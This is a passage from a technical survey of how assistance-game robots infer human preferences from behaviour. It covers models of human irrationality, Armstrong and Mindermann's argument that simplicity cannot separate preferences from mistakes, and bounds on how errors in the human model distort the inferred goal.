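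Steinhardt and Evans give a numerical example of a third case, procrastination. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working on it has a utility of −1 for her, and relaxing has a utility of 0. Finishing gives her a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The machine is given the utility of working and has to infer R from whether she works or relaxes each day. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice cares about the task but leaves it until the last day.

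One human model assumes that Alice is rational apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. Another also allows that she may be a *hyperbolic discounter*, someone who gives too much weight to the immediate present. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a person who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Alice may likewise intend every evening to work the next day, then change her mind when the day comes.

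After Alice has relaxed for six days, the machine with the first model is very confident that R is less than 1, meaning that finishing the task is not worth a day's work to her. The machine with the second model never becomes confident of this. When Alice does the work on day nine, the first machine's average estimate of R returns almost to where it started, because under its model only a lot of random noise could explain the whole sequence. It has been confidently wrong for days and has learned little about how much she cares. If it had acted on its estimate on day six, it might have cancelled the paper.

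Evans and colleagues had already built a program that infers preferences and biases together. In one example, a person visits a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model that assumes her preferences are consistent over time infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because her routes suggest that she gives in to temptation when she passes close to the shop. They also asked 120 people to explain similar routes, after showing them earlier trips on which the person had chosen the cafe. The explanations that people rated highest involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is evidence that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do, though people can also misread each other.

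Chan and colleagues tested the value of a correct model more systematically. They simulated people with eight kinds of departure from rationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion. They used simulations because nobody can observe a real person's reward function to check the answers against. They call the rule that turns a person's reward parameter into behaviour, biases included, a *planner*. A robot that treated these people as merely noisy sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. It often did much better if it knew the type of bias, even when it had the strength wrong.

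If the robot correctly models how a person plans, a biased person can be a better source of evidence about preferences than a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her preferences were, so the robot learned almost nothing from her. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching her gave the robot about as much information as halving the number of possibilities. Chan and colleagues take this as a reason to study human biases more closely, since it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational.

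### Good predictions and wrong preferences

The human model that predicts behaviour best may still be wrong about preferences. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but small errors about how she pursues it could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. The first model's mistake will show when a short cut to the goal appears and it predicts that she will carry on with the boring work.

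Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a model with better predictions can give worse inferences. They use a small example that fits the kitchen. The robot's designers record what a coffee lover does on three mornings and what a tea lover does on six. The coffee lover reaches for the coffee jar twice and fills the kettle once. The tea lover fills the kettle twice and reaches for the tea four times. In model 1, the probability of filling the kettle is 1/3 for both people, which matches the records exactly. In model 2, it is 1/3 for the coffee lover and 2/3 for the tea lover. The recorded actions are four times as probable under model 1 as under model 2.

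Now suppose that the robot sees only the actions and has to infer each person's preference, starting from even odds. Reaching for the coffee or the tea reveals the preference with certainty under either model, so only the three kettle mornings matter. Under model 1 the kettle is no evidence at all, and the robot gives the true preference a probability of 1/2 each time, or 1/8 for all three. Under model 2 it gives the tea lover 2/3 and the coffee lover 1/3, which makes 4/27, or about 0.148, for all three. Model 2 predicts actions less well but leads to better inferences, because its error offsets an error in the prior, which gives tea lovers only half of the mornings when they account for two thirds. Correcting one wrong assumption while leaving another in place can therefore make the robot's inferences worse.

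In other cases, even perfect prediction of behaviour would not be enough to identify a person's preferences. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it both predict his behaviour well across a wide range of circumstances. A machine that assists Bob should probably not offer him cigarettes at random moments, but it may not be able to learn this from his actions alone. Whether any amount of observation could distinguish between such theories is a further question.

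### Options the person never considered

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over the options the person was choosing from, so the designers must know what those options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. If she considered only the flashy packet, the formula divides a number by itself. The probability of her choice is then 1 whatever she prefers, so the purchase reveals nothing about her preferences. A robot that assumes she compared both packets will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

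If a person does something that isn't on the robot's list of her options, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied errors that the robot can't detect this way. In their simulation, a person demonstrates the best route across a grid containing lava from her own set of options, and the robot interprets her choice using a different set. They measured the harm as the true reward lost compared with a robot that had the right set.

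In each of the five classes of error tested, the median loss was zero because the robot usually behaved equally well. When the best route was in both the human's set of options and the robot's, a robot that left out some of her options tended to become overconfident, and one that added options she did not have tended to be underconfident. The average loss was large, at 2.06, only when the best route was missing from her set and each set contained routes that the other lacked. The largest single loss was 24.7. When the robot's set instead contained all of her options and some better ones, the average loss was 0.23 and the maximum 1.6.

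The worst cases occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks she had. Suppose she can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less of it. If every other route the robot thinks she could have taken is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that she likes long routes and lava, when in fact she dislikes both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of a large set, which makes this outcome less likely. But the peanut example shows that a set can also be too large. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew their sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. When they modelled a plausible human habit, considering only routes that end at the goal, the robot again learned a badly wrong reward function, with a loss of 0.67, because it wrongly counted a single route as one the person had rejected.

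### Literal and teaching humans

Milli and Dragan call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her objective and *pedagogic* if she chooses her actions to teach the robot. The robot has to assume that she is one or the other.

In their example, a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to take either, whereas a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the human take the pavement. If it assumes that she is literal, the probability that the grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. If it assumes that she is teaching, the probability rises to one. The robot will then be too confident if she was literal, while a robot that interprets a teacher literally will not be confident enough.

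Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where human and robot share the payoff, mistaking a literal human for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal human. The proof has three steps. First, a teacher does at least as well with a robot that expects teaching as with a literal robot, because the robot that expects teaching chooses its best response to her. Second, with a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a literal human, because teaching is meant to improve on literal behaviour and the proof assumes that it does not make the outcome worse. Third, a literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal robot's policy is the best response to her.

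They then tested the ranking on demonstrations by 60 people, which Ho and colleagues collected in 2016. The participants moved around a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive a bonus for the learner's points. As the theory predicts, the robot that modelled people as teachers did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

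Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations with this mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot. Real people must therefore have departed from the teaching model in other ways that the researchers could not identify. A mixed model predicted the demonstrations much better but did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan warn against replacing the problem of specifying an objective with the problem of specifying a human, which is as hard or harder.

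*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* answers with a case where a literal interpretation leaves the human unable to get what she wants. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and each of them has one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side of the stack. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A literal human who wants A must place her block at the side. If she wants B, either position will do, so she places it at the side half the time. Seeing a block at the side can therefore at most double the odds of A. If b is the robot's prior probability of A, its posterior cannot exceed

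2b / (1 + b)

This is an *inference ceiling*, and assuming a more rational human (a higher β) does not raise it. More generally, a ceiling appears whenever the best actions for one goal are also among the best actions for another. The same formula applies to the pavement, where b = 1/2 gives two thirds.

If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and the robot still assigns B the higher probability after seeing a block at the side. It then places its own block on top and completes shape B. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot treats this as clear evidence for B, so no move gets her shape A.

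A robot that expects teaching can get past the ceiling. It models a human who considers how a literal and slightly unreliable robot would respond to each move. After a block on top, the literal robot is sure that she wants B and will usually complete it. After a block at the side, it is less sure, so it is more likely to respond in a way that spoils B. A teacher who wants B should therefore use the top, while one who wants A has to use the side, because A needs both blocks there. If she does this reliably, the posterior for A of the robot that expects teaching approaches 1 when it sees a block at the side, whatever its prior was. She gives up nothing by teaching here, since both moves were equally good for B. But the conclusion depends on her responding to very small advantages. When b is below 1/3 and the imagined literal robot is nearly perfect, her β must grow exponentially with that robot's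 β for the signal to remain clear.

A calculation for the same blocks shows that the two papers are compatible. Suppose the prior probability of A is 0.1 and that this prior is accurate. A literal robot always builds B, so it is wrong 10 per cent of the time whether or not the human teaches. A robot that expects teaching is never wrong with a teacher, but with a literal human it is wrong whenever she wants B and places her block at the side, which is 45 per cent of the time. The robot that expects teaching therefore makes fewer errors overall than the literal robot only if more than about 78 per cent of people teach. If the prior probability of A is 0.3 instead, the threshold falls to about 14 per cent. The right assumption therefore depends on how many people teach, which the rules of the game do not specify.

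## Whether observation can supply the right human model

More experiments like the one with the coloured tiles could show how a wider range of people teach. But the researchers set the scores in that experiment, so they knew what every participant wanted. In a kitchen or a clinic, nobody has this information. A machine there observes only behaviour, and has to infer from it both what a person wants and what mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

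The argument that behaviour cannot supply both has five steps:

1. In an assistance game, the goal that the machine acts on depends on people's behaviour and on the human model that interprets it.
2. The human model determines which behaviour expresses a preference and which is a mistake.
3. To separate preferences from mistakes correctly is already to specify what people mean.
4. The designers have to supply the human model.
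5. The designers therefore still have to specify what people mean. They do so in the human model instead of in the reward function.

One could reject step 4 by proposing that the machine also learn the human model from behaviour. The machine would then need an assumption about how behaviour reveals people's mistakes. Learning that assumption would require another, so this reply may lead to an infinite regress.

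Steps 1 and 2 follow from the way Bayes' rule uses the human model. Step 3 could mean that separating preferences from mistakes takes some information that behaviour does not contain or, more strongly, that it takes as much work as writing down people's preferences directly. Assistance games would save designers no work if the stronger claim were true, but they could still save a great deal if only the weaker one is.

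### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, poses what he calls the *easy goal inference problem* to see what difficulty remains without any practical obstacles. A machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thinks this problem is still wide open, and very hard even when the person makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

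A machine with a table of what a person would do in every situation has nothing left to observe. Suppose a woman makes coffee at ten in the evening, lies awake until two, and says at breakfast that she should have had tea. The table includes all of this, along with what she would do if there were no coffee in the house and how she would answer any question about it. But it doesn't show whether her choice of coffee or her remark at breakfast reflects what she wants.

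A machine that uses the table only to predict her will make coffee at ten, because that is what she would do. More accurate predictions bring the machine closer to her behaviour, including her mistakes. Even a perfect imitator could be useful, since it might work faster or for longer than she can, but it would never make a better decision than she would. To improve on her decisions, the machine has to depart from the table somewhere, and where depends entirely on its model of her mistakes. It makes tea if the model counts the evening coffee as a mistake, and coffee if the model counts the remark at breakfast as one. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

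He adds that the usual machine learning methods cannot produce this model, because they select whichever model predicts best. Two models that make the same prediction for every entry in the table are equally accurate, even if they differ on which entries are mistakes.

In narrow tasks, a simple assumption about people's mistakes is often good enough. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, which they believe is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. Its developers fitted it to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Travellers mostly know where they are going and can tell a good route from a bad one. Christiano accepts that the approach can work for driving between two places, but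 doubts that it can for designing a city or running a company.

Economists have long inferred preferences in a similar way, by assuming that people maximise an expected reward given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers used purchases under that tax to estimate what drivers want, and calculated that lowering the car tax and raising the petrol tax would leave most citizens better off. Denmark could test the predicted sales by changing the tax, but sales figures could not show whether people were better off. That claim depends on the assumption that people buy the cars that are best for them.

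### Five explanations of three drinks

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized Christiano's difficulty. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is *compatible* with her observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the machine is given π exactly, so it only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

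Suppose the woman chooses between coffee and tea on three occasions, and her whole policy is to have coffee in the morning, tea in the afternoon and coffee late in the evening. All five pairs below are compatible with this policy. The last column gives the drinks a robot would serve her if it accepted the pair and maximised her reward.

| Explanation | What she values (R) | How she chooses (p) | Robot serves |
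|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1 for morning coffee, afternoon tea and evening tea; 0 otherwise | Takes the better drink by day; gives in to a craving for coffee at night | Coffee, tea, tea |
| No preferences | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed list, whatever she values | Anything |
| Always right | 1 for each drink she has; 0 otherwise | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Coffee, tea, coffee |
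| Always wrong | −1 for each drink she has; 0 otherwise | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Tea, coffee, tea |
| Everyday, reversed | −1 for morning coffee, afternoon tea and evening tea; 0 otherwise | Takes the worse drink by day; gives in to a craving for coffee at night | Tea, coffee, coffee |

Most people would accept something like the everyday explanation, in which the late coffee is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like "no preferences", "always right" and "always wrong" *degenerate*. Anyone can construct them from a list of her actions without understanding her. "No preferences" puts the whole list into the planner. "Always right" puts it into the reward function and adds a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. "Always wrong" reverses both that reward function and that planner, which produces the same actions.

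The same double reversal applies to the everyday explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R produces exactly the same behaviour as p applied to R. If the everyday explanation is true, a robot that accepts the reversed one will serve the wrong drink on all three occasions.

Observation cannot rule out any other reward function either, because whatever she values, a planner could ignore it and follow the list. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

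Researchers had long known that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function, but this ambiguity is milder when the person's decision rule is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for an expert who follows a known rule much like the Boltzmann one. Her behaviour determines the reward function except for a term that depends on the state, roughly a bonus that she gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. This term does not affect her choices. If she is fully rational, observing her in enough different environments can identify her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even this may not help if she is irrational in unknown ways.

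They then use a bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a robot could do if it cannot exclude any reward function. The *regret* of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

The drinks example shows why. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the robot serves all three drinks. The most it can lose is 2 per drink, by serving one worth −1 when the other is worth 1, or 6 a day. Suppose that on one occasion it serves coffee with probability q. If coffee is worth 1 and tea −1, its expected loss is 2(1 − q). If the values are reversed, its expected loss is 2q. These always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Under some reward function, the robot's expected loss over the three occasions is therefore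 at least 3, half the maximum. A robot that tosses a coin for each drink never has an expected loss above 3, so without further assumptions, watching her gives the robot no better guarantee than a coin toss. With a sensible prior over planners and rewards, it would do much better on average, but it cannot learn all of that prior by watching her.

### Whether simplicity can choose between them

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not favour the everyday explanation, although that explanation looks less contrived than its rivals. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

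Applying the planner in the simplest compatible pair to its reward function gives the woman's policy, so a program for the policy is at most a few symbols longer than a program for that pair. A program for each degenerate pair is at most a few symbols longer than one for the policy. "No preferences", for instance, adds only an empty reward function and an instruction to ignore it. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close in complexity to the simplest pair. Reversing a pair takes two minus signs, so the everyday explanation and its reversal are also about equally complex.

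The number of symbols these steps take depends on the programming language. A language could use a single character for the everyday explanation, which would make it far simpler than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign need only short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

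Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of length halves the probability of an explanation. If the two minus signs add 20 bits, the everyday explanation starts out about a million times as probable as its reversal. But a programmer could just as well build the language around planners that minimise, which would make the reversed explanation shorter, so the prior favours the right sign only if the designers have chosen a language that does.

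Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the everyday explanation to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture. They argue that a realistic planner would have to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, and that philosophers and economists have never found a simple method for making them.

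These arguments show that the everyday explanation is complex, but not that its rivals are simpler. A real person's policy is also very complex, and the shortest program for it might compute it from her actual preferences and biases. If so, the degenerate pairs would have to contain that program, which would make them slightly longer than the everyday explanation. However, the everyday explanation also specifies how far each of her actions falls short of the best one, and it may be that no short program for her behaviour contains that information.

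Which of these is right depends partly on how the brain works. Christiano doubts that the brain contains a suitable goal. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what it optimises is something like reproductive success, which we do not want a machine to pursue for us.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, under mild conditions, degenerate pairs still count as simple when the measure includes running time as well as program length. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs they constructed, but not mixtures of them. One mixture could use "no preferences" for the woman's mornings and "always right" for the rest of her day.

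### How much rationality to assume

Russell answered Armstrong's argument in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019). He agrees that people are not perfectly rational. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, presumably wanted to win, but a machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to infer from his losing moves that he wanted to lose. Russell thinks interpreting such behaviour correctly is a matter for empirical psychology, which can find out what people are unable to calculate.

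But Russell rejects the claim that behaviour cannot reveal preferences. He considers the idea that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but, because his decision-making was completely reversed, played the best moves he could and looked delighted when he won. This is the reversed pair in the table. Russell connects the idea with what the philosopher Donald Davidson called radical interpretation, and objects that it makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigned every time he had an obvious winning move, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win.

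Russell therefore proposes assuming *minimal rationality*, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. On this assumption, someone who takes a $1,000 bill rather than a lump of coal prefers the money. He says his disagreement with Armstrong may be a matter of emphasis.

The two positions are close. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and minimal rationality is one of them.

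Choosing between coffee and tea is easy, so minimal rationality excludes "always wrong" and the reversed everyday explanation. It does not exclude "always right", in which the woman makes the obvious choice every time, or "no preferences", in which no choice is better than another. To interpret Lee Sedol's play, a machine also has to assume that he has the same goal in hard positions as in easy ones. Otherwise it could conclude that he wanted to win only in the positions where he played well.

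With these two assumptions, a machine can identify mistakes of calculation. They help less with the late coffee, or with Bob, the smoker who may or may not value smoking, because neither choice requires much calculation. Russell includes weakness of will and loss of temper among people's departures from rationality. To count the late coffee as weakness of will, a machine needs a further assumption, perhaps that what the woman says after a night's sleep matters more than what she does at ten in the evening.

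People agree less about assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Other research found that the order of survey questions changes how people describe their values.

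Psychology does not remove the need for normative assumptions, because psychologists make them too. An experiment can show that the digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay. To call this a bias, rather than a preference for prices that match those digits, the experimenters have to assume that the digits should not matter. Few people would dispute that assumption, but the experimenters did not get it from observation.

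Similar assumptions determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes people buy something. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a naive system would conclude that people really like the product. But the purchases are equally compatible with the advertisement overriding preferences that had not changed.

Looking inside a person's head would add evidence about what they want, but it would not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Bob can beat her hand only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, judging from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose, judging from his manner. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether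 it estimates its chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. Even then, the observer would have to trust that the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

Hadfield-Menell makes the same point in the AXRP interview. A pattern of firing neurons might reliably predict what a person does next, but the pattern could be the anticipation of ice cream or the trigger of a tic that the person dislikes and cannot stop. He says that no one can tell the two apart by observation without making normative assumptions, and he considers this a core part of the problem of aligning machines with people.

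### Spreading belief over many human models

The designers do not have to commit themselves to one human model. They can give the machine several and let it update its probabilities for all of them. If m stands for a human model, the probability of an action given the reward parameter θ becomes an average:

P(a | θ) = Σ P(m | θ) × P(a | θ, m)

In the clinic, the patient valued her health, and model B, which allowed for false beliefs, was correct. A machine that used only model A became almost certain that she did not value her health. A machine that starts with even odds between the two models avoids this error with enough observations. After the same seven refusals and three acceptances, it puts the probability that she values her health at 0.40, and after 100 offers with the same rate of refusal, at about 0.89.

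This works because the right explanation predicts a different rate of refusal from the wrong ones. But a patient who believes that a test is dangerous may refuse it more often because she values her health. Suppose model C swaps model B's figures, so that she refuses with probability 0.8 if she values her health and 0.7 if she does not. A machine that considers models B and C has two explanations for a refusal rate of 70 per cent. Either model B is right and she values her health, or model C is right and she does not. No number of refusals can change the odds between these explanations. If the designers initially gave model B a probability of 0.9, the machine's probability that she values her health will approach 0.9. If they gave each model 0.5, that probability will stay at 0.5.

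*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general limit on methods that use only observations. If two possible worlds produce the same observations but call for different actions, such a method must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More observations of the same kind don't help, but a reliable statement of preference, an intervention or a justified restriction on the possible worlds can.

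A doctor could convince the patient that the test is safe and then offer it again. If she now accepts, she probably values her health. This inference assumes she is minimally rational, so that if she values her health, she will take a safe and useful test. An intervention helps only when the explanations predict different responses to it. Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs predict the same behavior in every situation, including her response to the doctor.

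Designers who spread belief over many models must still choose the models and their starting probabilities. Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the proof that having a robot in an assistance game is no worse than having none depends on assumptions about the robot's prior over rewards. Hadfield-Menell suggests fitting the prior to data for a product with many users, and making it as broad as possible for studying worst cases. He worries more about what the prior leaves out. If a social network records how much people engage with it but not how much they regret doing so, none of the reward functions available to it can include regret.

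### Asking people what they want

If the woman said that she would rather have tea in the evening, this would help a robot that already assumes people usually mean what they say about drinks. But her policy includes everything she says, so the theorem applies to her words as well. Under "always right", she values both drinking the coffee and saying the next morning that she regrets it.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell recalls a program built by his colleague Robert Wilensky to help people use the Unix operating system. A user might ask it to make more space on a disk. Deleting every file would make space, but the user has a larger plan and needs most of those files for it. Russell also cites the philosopher Paul Grice, who pointed out that people often do not mean exactly what they say. Someone who asks whether you can pass the salt wants the salt, not a report on your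 physical abilities. To interpret either request, the listener needs a model of how people's words depend on what they want.

Hadfield-Menell says that words can convey as much detail as a person likes, but, like the codes for staples and paperclips, they can do unlimited damage if the machine decodes them by a different rule. He jokes that choosing a code turns a preference specification problem into a "preference specification specification problem". In his account, ordinary behaviour conveys less, but people tend to avoid their worst options, which at least in theory limits how wrong the machine can be.

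People may also not know what they want. Russell says he has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he does not know whether he would like it. A machine that asked him would have to judge how reliable his answer was.

### Where the regress stops

Designers can describe any number of levels of assumptions, about preferences, about mistakes, about how people reveal their mistakes, and so on. A Bayesian machine avoids an infinite regress because averaging over these levels gives a single prior over pairs of planners and reward functions, which the designers can write down in a finite program. Hadfield-Menell describes it as a joint prior over what people might want and how they might turn their wants into behaviour. Observing behaviour then changes the odds between pairs that predict different behaviour, but leaves the odds between pairs that predict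 the same behaviour as the designers set them.

So the regress stops at a finite set of assumptions, and only some of them can be tested by observing behaviour. This supports the weaker reading of step 3. Whether it also supports the stronger one depends on how much the assumptions must contain.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that a machine can infer more about a person's preferences if it assumes more about how she behaves. If it assumes only that she learns from experience, so that her average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero, it can generally infer only her favourite action in each situation. A robot could learn that she prefers coffee to tea but not whether she would walk to the shop to get coffee. If the machine assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, it can also estimate the rewards themselves, with an error that depends on how often she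 visits each state. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead gets the missing information from tasks in which researchers already know the person's reward.

The designers can also choose how much the reward parameter should cover. Hadfield-Menell says that θ could represent everything that would really be good for a person, and its connection with her behaviour may then be extremely complicated. Or it could represent what she feels like today, which is easier to infer from her behaviour, but it changes, and the basic game requires θ to stay fixed. This second choice makes the human model easier to get right, but the machine then serves her passing wishes, so it would presumably bring her the coffee at ten.

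The stronger reading of step 3 does not follow from the theorem. The assumption of minimal rationality applies equally to Kasparov, the patient and the woman in the kitchen, and would apply to preferences that no designer had thought of. A list of preferences would have to cover each person and situation separately. Such general assumptions could therefore save the designers much work, at least where people broadly agree about what counts as a mistake.

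Nobody has shown that a short list of assumptions would be enough for a machine to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Christiano suspects that describing how people depart from rationality is no easier than describing their behaviour completely. Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful that a few minimal assumptions and enough data would suffice, but they leave finding those assumptions to future work. For addiction, temptation and conflicts between a person's present and later wishes, the designers would have to take a side in disputes that people have not resolved. Any list will contain errors, so its usefulness also depends on how much a small error can change the goal the machine infers.

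## How far a small error in the human model distorts the inferred goal

No human model will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right goal. If the error in the goal shrinks as the model improves, psychologists and engineers can make steady progress, but if a tiny error can reverse the goal, a better model offers little assurance until it is perfect. Two groups of researchers have proved theorems on this question and drawn nearly opposite conclusions.

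Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are the more optimistic. They measure the error in the human model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If p(a) is the real probability of an action and q(a) is the probability under the human model, the divergence is

D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

The KL divergence from a person's actual behaviour to the human model's predictions is zero when the two agree on the probability of every action. If a woman has coffee on 90 mornings out of 100 and the model predicts 95, the divergence is about 0.02. If the model predicts 20, it is about 1.15. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the goal by the squared distance between the true θ and the one the robot infers. Their robot picks the single θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable under its human model, rather than keeping a posterior.

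### A habit too rare to notice

Their first theorem applies when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much milk to pour. For any human model, any set of observations and any divergence above zero, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that divergence but whose θ the robot gets wrong by at least about half the range of possible values.

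An example adapted from Hong and colleagues shows how a small error in the human model can badly distort the inferred goal. A woman fills her cup with a mixture of coffee and milk, and a robot infers her preference θ, which is close to 0 if she likes her coffee black and close to 1 if she likes it milky. The robot's model of her is right except that people who like black coffee are a billion times as likely as it assumes to fill 99 per cent of the cup with milk. If the amount has to match to within a trillionth of a cup, they do this on only about 6 mornings in 10,000, and the divergence between the model and their actual behaviour is about 0.01. But if the robot sees her pour this amount, it concludes that she likes milk, when she almost certainly does not.

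The divergence weights each error by how often the action occurs, so it stays small even when the model is very wrong about a very rare action. The theorem takes the observations as given and then constructs a person whose odd habits match them. Hong and colleagues consider such a match unlikely in practice, since real people's habits do not depend on what a robot happened to record.

### When the error stays in proportion

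Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming that behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c, so it can't have two separate peaks. On this assumption, and if the data single out one best θ, the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) × D

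where D is the average divergence over the situations the person actually encounters.

No set of probabilities gives a person's real behaviour a higher average log-probability than the true set does. With unlimited data, the average log-probability under the human model can therefore be at most D higher for the robot's chosen θ than for the true θ. If the two are a distance d apart, the difference must be at least c × d²/2 because of the curvature, so c × d²/2 cannot exceed D.

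The value of c matters a great deal, as two versions of the coffee example show. Let θ be the difference in value between coffee and tea, and let the robot assume a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1. Suppose the true θ is 2.94, for which the model predicts coffee on 95 mornings out of 100, but the woman is sleepy and has it on only 90. The robot infers a θ of 2.20, and the squared error is 0.56, below the bound of 0.87. Suppose instead that the true θ is 6.91, for which the model predicts coffee on 999 mornings out of 1,000, and she has it on 990. The divergence is smaller, at 0.014, but the robot infers 4.60, so its error in θ is about three times as large. When someone almost always makes the same choice, the curve is nearly flat, and a few extra slips change the estimate a lot.

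Log-concavity can also fail for people with no strange habits. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A robot that sees the person move up could explain it by either a low θ or a high θ, and a slight change in the human model can decide which one the robot infers.

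They also bound the divergence when the person has a wrong idea of how the world works or is short-sighted. Both bounds grow in proportion to the bias, but the constants can be very large. Suppose there are five possible actions, rewards of up to 4, and a person who discounts the future at 0.98 per step while the robot assumes 0.97. The formula then guarantees only that the divergence is below about 670, which is too loose to be useful in practice. The case for optimism therefore depends largely on experiments.

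### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

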